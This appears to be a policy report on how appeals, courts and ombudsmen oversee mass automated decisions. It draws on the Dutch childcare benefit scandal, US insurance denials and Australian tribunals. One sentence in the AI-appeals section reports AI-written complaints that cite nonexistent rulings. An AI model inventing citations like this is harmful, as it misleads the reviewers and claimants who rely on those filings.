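The model influenced who was checked, but a strict reading of the law determined how much they had to repay. A parent with €300 unaccounted for would have lost the whole year's benefit even if the office had picked the file at random. A fairer model would have changed which families faced these debts, but not how harsh the debts were. Reading the law more mildly would have made them much less ruinous, though the selection would have been just as unfair.

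The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input to the model, used nationality when looking for organised fraud, and kept records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens when it no longer needed them. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for these three violations in December 2021. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which had held the details of about 270,000 people.

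Dual nationality appeared in the office's records and fraud investigations, but the model's input only separated Dutch from non-Dutch applicants. Someone with both a Dutch and a Moroccan passport would presumably have counted as Dutch in the model. Accounts of the scandal often conflate these findings.

A low income also raised the score. Parents with low incomes received the largest share of their childcare costs as benefit, so they had more to repay if the office cut the benefit to zero.

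A team of fraud investigators, rather than the model, selected some of the victims. The team looked into childminding agencies and then into the parents who used them. The best-known group of victims came under suspicion this way because they had all used one agency in Eindhoven.

Appeals were unlikely to expose unfair selection of either kind. The Council of State's self-examination lists twenty types of dispute that came up in its childcare benefit cases, such as missing contracts, late payments and unpaid court fees. The list, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't include disputes about why the office had picked a parent for a check.

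### How the courts ruled

A parent could file an objection with the benefits office, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State. The office often failed to correct mistakes at the objection stage and rarely held a hearing. Between 2008 and 2020 the Council of State dealt with 1,875 childcare benefit appeals and ruled on 1,591. About 1,000 of the rulings concerned parents whose benefit the office had cut to zero.

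The self-examination doesn't give an overturn rate, but it states that parents won on some points; they did not win on the all-or-nothing reading. The overturn rate on that question was therefore zero for about eight years. The correction for reviewer error doesn't help with a rate of zero, because it can't recover wrong decisions that reviewers never recognise as wrong.

Not all of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, however. The Raad van State published examples from its files that show how widely the cases varied:

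| Ruling | Benefit for the year | Not accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | €60,000 | €58,400 | 97% |
| June 2016 | €9,589 | €296 | 3% |
| January 2018 | €17,061 | €190 | 1% |
| October 2019, for 2014 | €15,937 | €2,174 | 14% |
| October 2019, for 2015 | €15,937 | €8,016 | 50% |

In the first case, a proportional reading would have left the parents with almost the same debt. The early cases were mostly of this kind, and the court adopted its strict reading with them in mind. From the end of 2012, it regularly applied the same reading to parents who could account for much of the money. The self-examination doesn't count how many of the 1,000 cases were of each kind, so the share of wrong decisions is unknown.

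From 2016 the court relaxed its approach in some respects. It allowed the office to go back no more than five years, and barred it from recovering benefit over small "rounding differences". The parent in the January 2018 case still had to repay thousands of euros because of €190.

The court also increasingly steered cases towards settlements, in which the office might agree to make a more favourable decision or offer a payment plan. Researchers found about 100 such cases since 2015 in the files. The court had not recorded them as settlements, and the district courts didn't know about them. Only 154 appeals were withdrawn from 2015 to 2020. If the settled cases ended as withdrawals, about two-thirds of the withdrawals were partial successes for parents. An overturn rate based on rulings would not count them. The self-examination concludes that the settlements also delayed the court in abandoning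 the strict line, because they made the outcomes of individual cases less harsh.

### What the district courts did

The district courts published their own review in October 2021. Most judges recalled little reason to doubt the office's decisions between 2010 and 2014. In many of those cases the parents had no proof of payment, and often no valid contract with the childminder. Some courts had seen strong signs of deliberate abuse by agencies and parents, and concluded they should apply the rules strictly.

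According to the district courts' figures, parents withdrew 21.2% of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1% at the hearing or later. Schuurmans (2021), a law professor who sat on the outside committee that followed the Council of State's self-examination, was startled by these numbers because administrative law is meant to be accessible. Some of these parents may have reached an agreement with the office rather than given up.

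The district court in Rotterdam disagreed with the Council of State's strict approach. Between 2013 and 2015 it ruled that parents should repay an amount in proportion to what they had failed to prove, and it wrote to the Council to explain why. Judges from both levels discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014, and the Council later discussed it internally. The Council did not change its approach, never replied to the letter, and did not address Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings.

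### Why the judges deferred

More than sixty judges took part in the Council of State's childcare benefit cases, and they debated the strict line intensively in 2014 and 2016. The Council's self-examination found no single reason why they kept it.

One reason the court upheld wrong decisions was that in 2011 and 2012, when it had seen few such cases, it had interpreted the law as leaving no room for a proportional outcome. It later called this a trap of its own making. Some judges and staff lawyers also recalled that colleagues put great weight on treating all cases alike, and that it was hard to raise their unease about the result in a particular case.

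The judges also relied on what the benefits office told them. When they asked how a debt would affect a family, the office's representatives said that parents could pay according to their means in 24 monthly instalments, and that the office would not collect the rest. This arrangement applied only to parents the office did not accuse of intent or gross negligence. The office also ignored certain debts when it calculated what parents could afford, so even parents with a payment plan could face forced collection. The judges saw little of this because disputes about collection went to different courts.

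The office also argued that parents would have no incentive to pay their own share if they risked losing only that amount. This concern was reasonable, since the office had few means of checking whether parents had paid. It justifies some penalty for not paying, but hardly one of €7,000 for a missing €300.

Politics also played a part. From 2013 to 2015 the news media reported heavily on benefit fraud, and Parliament repeatedly pressed ministers to be stricter. It rejected a motion to investigate how harsh the recoveries were. Before October 2019, legal scholars published no critical commentary that might have warned the court.

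These explanations come from the court's own inquiry. Independent moderators led many of the interviews, but the outside committee could not tell how hard the moderators had pressed interviewees or how widely people shared particular views. The committee had urged the court to examine whether its culture had contributed, and did not think the interviews gave a clear answer.

### The ombudsman's report on 232 families

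After complaints, the National Ombudsman investigated how the benefits office had treated 232 families who used the Eindhoven agency. In August 2017, two years before the court changed course, he reported that the office had abruptly stopped their benefit and had been disproportionately harsh. He recommended that it apologise to the families and compensate them. The office did not start paying compensation until late 2019, after the government's advisory committee had called for it.

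The Council of State had already ruled for some of these parents in March 2017, finding that the office had stopped their payments carelessly and against the rules on suspending benefit. Those parents had first lost their objections and their appeals to the district court. Only a few of the families had gone on to the Council of State, but the ombudsman's report covered all 232, including those who had given up.

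Because the court had sided with these parents, it probably didn't think the ombudsman's criticism applied to its own rulings. The March ruling concerned how the office stopped payments and left the all-or-nothing reading in place.

The ruling also prompted Sandra Palmen-Schlangen, who coordinated specialist legal advice at the benefits office, to write a sharply critical internal memo two days later. The consultancy PwC later established that the tax authority had done nothing with it. Palmen-Schlangen is now the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents, and in October 2026 she answered questions from Parliament about new delays (Palmen-Schlangen, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Moinat over een artikel in Trouw*).

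### The change of course in October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State ended the all-or-nothing approach in two rulings. It reinterpreted the same provisions to require the benefits office to weigh the size of the fault against the consequences for the parents. It said the many cases before it had made the financial damage increasingly clear. It also referred to publications by the ombudsman and a government advisory council, so the ombudsman's work did influence the court, though slowly.

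The parents who had received €15,937 for 2015 and could not account for €8,016 would still have to repay about half of the benefit. But the court also allowed parents who had lost under its earlier rulings to have their benefit reassessed. The Australian tribunal's rulings never did this for other people whose debts had been calculated by averaging. Parliament later added the missing hardship provisions to the law. In 2020 the court dealt with only nine childcare benefit appeals, six of which were withdrawn.

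### Compensation

Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them. These numbers don't give an error rate either, because people chose whether to apply and the scheme covers several kinds of harsh treatment besides the all-or-nothing reading.

The government has finished nearly all the individual assessments, according to its progress report for the first half of 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). Many parents are now claiming for further losses. The foundation that handles many of these claims completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675 for every eligible parent to get an offer by the end of 2027, according to *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland,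 2026).

Slow internal review is part of the delay. Thousands of objections are still open, and the budget for the whole operation is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. In a letter to Parliament, published by 1848.nl as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the government says its 2027 target is under pressure partly because of the time it takes to decide objections to the assessments.

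The final cost may also depend on what the state owes the victims' children. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government in Parliament about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

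## Who appeals, and whether appeals change later decisions

Only a few of the 232 Dutch families in the ombudsman's report took their cases as far as the Council of State. Some of the most detailed research on why people don't appeal comes from American health insurance. This research rarely records whether software made a denial, so it shows how people respond to adverse decisions in general.

### How many people challenge a denial

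The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* is based on a survey of 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance, conducted between July and October 2025. Of these adults, 21% said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. About half of those people appealed.

Counts of formal appeals are far lower. *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) reports that people with individually bought plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. In Pennsylvania's marketplace, insurers denied more than 2 million claims in 2022 and received 2,165 internal appeals (WHYY, *Most U.S. adults don't know they can fight insurance denials*), or about one appeal for every 900 denials.

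These figures measure different things. The survey counts people who remember being refused recommended care, and some of them may count a phone call to the insurer as an appeal. The insurers' figures count every rejected bill, including many that a doctor's office corrects and resubmits without the patient knowing. The survey may also overstate how many people appeal. In the part of the sample drawn from postal addresses, only 14% of those contacted responded, and people who ignore surveys may be more likely to ignore denial letters.

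Among people who challenged a refusal before treatment, 30% got the care they wanted, a quarter got approval for a different kind of care, and a third got nothing. The overturn rate is therefore 30%, or about 55% if approval for a different kind of care counts as a partial win.

### Why people don't try

Duffy, Frasco and Trish (2024) surveyed 1,135 American adults for *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*. Of these, 203 had received a medical bill in the past year that they disagreed with or couldn't afford, and about 61% of this group contacted the billing office. Among those who didn't, 86% thought contacting the office wouldn't change the bill, 34% felt uncomfortable about doing it and 26% didn't have time. Only 4% said they didn't know how.

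Many of them were probably too pessimistic. Of the 37 people who contacted the office about a suspected mistake and received an answer, 25 had the bill corrected. For *Rationing by Inconvenience*, Yaver (2024) surveyed 1,340 adults about insurance denials and interviewed 110 patients, doctors and former insurance executives. Just over half of the patients who appealed had won. Yet most respondents guessed that insurers reverse fewer than 20% of denials, and those who did were especially unlikely to appeal, according to *How Prior Authorization Drives Inequality in Health Care*. Some of these pessimists may have had weaker cases, so the success rate among people who appealed doesn't show how often the others would have won.

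In other surveys, more people seem not to know the procedure. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers in the U.S.* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that over half of low-income adults who didn't challenge a bill were unsure of their rights or of whom to contact. The difference from Duffy's 4% may be due to the surveys' wording, since someone can know how to telephone a billing office without knowing that the law allows an appeal against the insurer.

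Whether people contact the billing office also depends on traits unrelated to whether the bill was right. Duffy and colleagues found that extroverted people and people with more financial knowledge were more likely to contact the office, and agreeable people were less likely.

### Are the people most often refused the least likely to appeal?

Mistaken denials of preventive care, such as cancer screening, probably fall more often on disadvantaged patients. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) found that insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 a year and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. Insurers denied 2.44% of claims from Hispanic patients, 2.04% from Black patients and 1.13% from White patients. American law makes much of this care free to the patient, so many of these denials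 should not have left anyone with a bill. Billing errors, which are not the patient's fault, caused denials nearly twice as often for the least educated patients as for the most educated.

The same researchers then tracked 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. According to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, households earning under $50,000 were the least likely to have a denial contested and least likely to have it reversed. Education made no difference. The data don't show whether the patient or the doctor's office contested a denial, so differences in how well clinics are staffed may explain part of the income gap.

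The difference in reversals was small. About 48% of denied claims were reversed for low-income households, compared with 52% for those earning over $100,000 (OR Manager, 2025). If those rates applied to the preventive claims, about 1,100 denials would remain for every 100,000 claims from the poorest households, compared with 490 for the richest. Raising the poorest households' reversal rate to 52% would remove only about 80 of the 1,100. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different services and income brackets, but it suggests that making appeals easier would help poorer patients much less than reducing mistakes on their claims.

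Yaver's survey only partly supports this picture. *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, reports that someone earning $25,000 a year was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than someone earning $100,000. But Yaver writes in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Full Costs of Our Health Insurance Maze* that disadvantaged patients did not seem systematically more likely to receive a denial. The survey covered all kinds of care and relied on people's memories, so it may have missed denials that a claims database would count, such as when someone gets an unexpected bill without realising that it follows from a denial.

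The studies' findings on race also differ. In the claims data, minority patients contested fewer denials but won more often when they did. The researchers suggest that some of these patients may have contested only the most obvious mistakes, which would leave many less obvious ones uncorrected. Yaver, however, found that Black and Hispanic people with public Medicaid insurance were significantly less likely to win. The claims data covered only private insurance, so both findings could be right.

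Evidence on the least educated people is too limited to rely on. Duffy and colleagues estimated that people without a high school diploma had a 20% chance of contacting the billing office, compared with over 60% for everyone else. But only seven people in that group had a problem bill, and the confidence interval runs from below zero to 47%. People with three or more chronic conditions were more than twice as likely as healthy people to get a problem bill (32% compared with 13%), so the sickest people have the most bills to dispute.

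Many patients also rely on someone else to deal with the insurer. *Nationwide Analysis of Legal Barriers to Cancer Care* examined people who called for legal help. The odds that a call was mainly about health insurance were about twice as high when a health professional called for the patient as when the patient called. In *Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care*, a study of low-income New Yorkers, advocates resolved 81% of denials of medically necessary care, sometimes just by finding a wrong billing code. That figure comes from only 22 denials, and the study had no comparison group.

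All these studies concern American health care, where a doctor's office often has a reason to fight a denial because it wants to be paid. A benefit claimant or social media user usually has no such ally, so differences in income, language or confidence could matter more. However, *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (Platt, Sunkin and Calvo, 2009), a study of English councils, found more court challenges in poorer areas, even after allowing for the number of local legal aid lawyers. People in those areas probably also depend on more council decisions, such as those on housing, so they may not challenge a larger share of them.

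### Appeals written with AI

AI tools could remove some of these obstacles. A chatbot can explain a denial letter, find the rule that applies and write the appeal in good English in a few minutes. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) describes how these tools can also reuse a regulator's wording. For example, if an insurer insists on an X-ray before an MRI scan, the appeal can use the wording of a decision in which California's regulator overturned a similar refusal.

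There is much less evidence on whether such tools raise the number of appeals or the share that succeed. The closest work concerns complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes them to the bank or lender. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites observational and experimental work by Sang and Bae, who found that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints and that the language of these complaints differs measurably from that of others. Firms gave tangible relief in 21.9% of the complaints in the bureau's database, according to *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023). Comparing AI-drafted complaints with that average would give only weak evidence of the tool's effect, because people who use ChatGPT may also have better records or larger sums at stake. A fair test would offer the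 tool to a random half of people who receive a denial, then count how many in each half appeal and how many win.

In the survey, the most common reason for doing nothing was the belief that nothing would change. Drafting help saves time and spares people an awkward phone call, but a tool that showed them how often similar appeals succeed might lead to more appeals than one that only drafted letters.

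More appeals won't necessarily improve decisions. Horný and Hoagland point out that automation has also made it much cheaper for insurers to issue denials they later reverse, and to process the appeals. The UK Financial Ombudsman Service has already received long AI-written submissions that cite nonexistent rulings. If outside reviewers receive several times as many appeals without more staff, they will have less time for each one.

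### Four steps from one error to a better system

Suppose that Ruth, the cleaner whose benefit claim failed because of another woman's savings, wins her appeal. To oversee the software as well as help Ruth, somebody has to complete four steps:

1. Notice the error: the £31,000 belongs to someone else.
2. Correct Ruth's case by paying the benefit.
3. Find and repair similar cases, by searching for everyone refused on a match of name and date of birth alone.
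4. Change the system so that it requires another detail, such as a National Insurance number, before it treats two people as the same.

A tribunal can do the first two. The third and fourth normally depend on the agency, which has the other files and controls the software. The agency may stop after paying Ruth, since nobody else has complained.

Complaints to American insurance regulators rarely lead beyond the second step. In 2021, state insurance departments received 259,345 official complaints, which led to 1,474 completed examinations of how insurers treat their customers, or one for every 176 complaints. Many complaints are unfounded or repeat one another, so far fewer examinations than complaints are needed, but the totals don't show how many faults the regulators missed.

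### Do organisations learn from losing?

For a long time, most researchers thought that court rulings did little to improve public administration. Platt and colleagues tested this with figures for 149 English councils from 2002 to 2005. They compared the number of judicial review challenges against each council with its rating of zero to four stars in the government's performance assessments. Councils faced an average of five challenges a year, although one faced 103 in 2002.

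Councils with more challenges had lower ratings. The number of challenges was also closely correlated with the number of complaints to the local government ombudsman, so large differences in complaints between similar organisations may be some indication of quality.

More surprisingly, among councils with the same number of challenges in a given year, those where the number had risen had slightly better ratings. Platt and colleagues cautiously interpret this as evidence that a sudden increase in litigation pushes a council to improve. They warn that something else may have caused both the increase and the better ratings, and that critics dispute whether the star ratings measure quality.

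The study shows that challenges and quality are related, but it is weak evidence that challenges improve quality. Suppose two councils each face ten challenges this year, but last year one faced five and the other ten. The model predicts a better rating for the first. The increase may have prompted the first council to improve, or the second may have been bad for longer. The estimates fit both explanations. For a given number of challenges last year, each extra challenge this year goes with a slightly lower rating (−0.051 + 0.032 = −0.019 on the model's scale).

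The interviews with council staff give a better reason to think rulings can help, because officials often welcomed judgments that clarified the law, particularly on how to balance one person's needs against everyone else's. English courts rarely award compensation in these cases, so councils that changed their practice were not doing it just to avoid paying compensation.

*Learning from merits review* (2024), by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined how four agencies learn from tribunal rulings. The agencies handle immigration, disability support, workers' compensation and benefits, and together accounted for 96% of applications to the main federal tribunal. The study drew on the agencies' internal documents and 14 interviews. All four agencies shared lessons from rulings in some way, but only the disability and workers' compensation agencies had an organisation-wide approach.

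The biggest gap was in settled cases, because none of the agencies put much effort into analysing why they had settled. About three-quarters of tribunal cases at the workers' compensation agency ended in a settlement, as did about three-quarters of disputes over disability support plans. At Services Australia, the benefits agency, 81% of second-stage appeals where the agency had a lawyer were settled. Agencies tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so they were neglecting many of the decisions most likely to contain mistakes.

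Rulings also often failed to reach the people who make first decisions. Agencies tended to leave appeals to fairly junior lawyers, and in many cases sent documents to the tribunal without attending the hearing. In parts of the immigration department, decision-makers heard little or nothing about tribunal outcomes. Staff there could go on refusing applications under a procedure that the department's own lawyers no longer defended.

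The disability agency argued that most of its rulings depend on one person's needs and have little value as precedents. The ombudsman partly accepted this. But some people were appealing just to fix errors that internal review had left in place, and the public perceived that the agency would fund certain kinds of housing only for those who appealed. People can see a pattern like that only by looking at many cases together.

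Services Australia did better with formal rulings. One of its branches checks each tribunal decision for wider implications before passing it to the staff who carry it out. In its *Statement of Commitment learning from merits review*, the agency promises a legal review of every decision the tribunal changes. That wording may leave out cases the agency settles. The ombudsman examined procedures rather than results, so his report doesn't show whether agencies with better procedures later made fewer mistakes.

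Thomas (2014), in *Administrative Justice, Better Decisions, and Organisational Learning*, notes a long-standing argument that a "culture of disbelief" shapes immigration decisions. Better procedures may not solve such a problem, because an official who expects applicants to lie can read a lost appeal as a sign that the judge was too trusting.

### Comparing ways to make review reach further

**Automatic referral.** Automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage starts only after someone files a first appeal. The surveys suggest this is too late, because so many people never file one. For other private plans, federal rules also limit outside review to denials based on medical necessity, which made up just 5% of all denials in a study cited by the Commonwealth Fund. Sending every denial to an outside reviewer would avoid both problems, but Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials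 of prior authorization in 2024, about 25 times the number of appeals the reviewer received in 2022. Referring a random sample of unappealed denials would cost far less and show how many of them were wrong.

Under Robodebt, unpublished tribunal rulings did little to help later claimants. Australia's new tribunal must publish its significant decisions, and a senior panel can issue guidance decisions that most other members must take into account. This should make rulings more consistent, but agencies may still disagree with them. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by "income apportionment", a method of dividing wages between benefit periods. Two months later the department announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law. The department may have been right, and only a higher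 court could settle the question. Because the tribunal's decision was published, claimants and the ombudsman could at least see the disagreement.

An ombudsman who can investigate without a complaint can examine records that no appeal would reveal, such as the settlements above. But this power is useful only if the ombudsman suspects a problem and is willing to press the agency on it. The Australian ombudsman had the same power during Robodebt but did not settle whether the debts were lawful.

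**Random audits.** Audits can reach people who never appeal, but they don't improve decisions by themselves. The earlier checking programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, even though, according to *Quality review of mass adjudication*, the Board's lawyers wrote to the judge when they found a legal error in a draft. In a Stanford University press release republished by Medical Xpress (2019), one of the researchers said the Board was using some of its best lawyers to produce "an essentially arbitrary number". In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and Marcus argue that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve. Congress's audit office, the GAO, later found that the Board still hadn't fully assessed what caused its most common errors. By contrast, the outside audit of Medicare Advantage in 2019 led to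 clearer rules for every insurer. Independence and attention to causes may explain the difference, but two cases are too few to show this.

The case for recording the use of software is mostly practical. Horný and Hoagland write that claims data become substantially more useful to researchers when linked to information on insurers' use of automation and AI. An agency needs similar information for the third step. If Ruth's agency recorded which match rule produced each refusal, staff could list in minutes everyone refused under the faulty rule. Without that record, they would have to open the files one at a time.

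**A duty to reopen similar cases** would directly address the third step and help people who didn't appeal because they were ill, busy or pessimistic. The dispute over income apportionment shows that the duty would have to specify whose interpretation of the law applies. Otherwise, an agency could reopen thousands of cases and repeat the mistake in all of them. People shouldn't have to submit a new application for relief when the agency already has the necessary records, since those who didn't appeal may not apply either.

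### Can individual complaints oversee mass decisions?

One reason not to rely on complaints is that an insurer can profit from wrong denials even when every appeal succeeds. Suppose its software wrongly denies 10,000 claims worth $1,000 each. If patients appeal 1% of the denials and win every time, the insurer pays out $100,000 and keeps $9.9 million, which gives it a strong reason not to change the software. Appeals by doctors' offices may not change this much, because appealing is expensive for them too. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which the cost of appeals came to about half the denied revenue.

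Some faults don't appear in any single file. If software flags one group three times as often as another, each person's record may look reasonable, and a tribunal that sees only one record has nothing to compare it with. Software can also make thousands of similar decisions before the first appeal reaches a hearing.

American lawyers have debated a version of this problem since 1970, when the Supreme Court ruled in Goldberg v. Kelly that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before the state cut off their benefits. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* describes quality assurance, in which an agency systematically checks its own decisions, as the leading academic response to the limits of such hearings. The researchers tested that response in the veterans' programme, where it failed.

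Defenders of complaints can reply that audits and tests find only the faults someone thought to look for. For example, families in Northern Ireland knew that they fly home through Dublin, but HMRC's pilot did not reveal this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can uncover harms that central evaluations miss, though someone has to combine the reports before anyone can act on them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes statistical tests for combining reports about a specific system. Any such test has to account for groups that report less than others, such as low-income patients, who appeal less.

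Complaints can also reveal rare faults that a random audit might miss. Suppose an agency makes 10 million decisions a year and a fault causes an error in one of every 1,000. A random audit of 400 decisions has a 67% chance of including no affected cases. If only 1% of the 10,000 people affected complain, the agency will still receive 100 complaints about the same fault. Whether staff notice the pattern depends on whether those complaints go to the same person or team.
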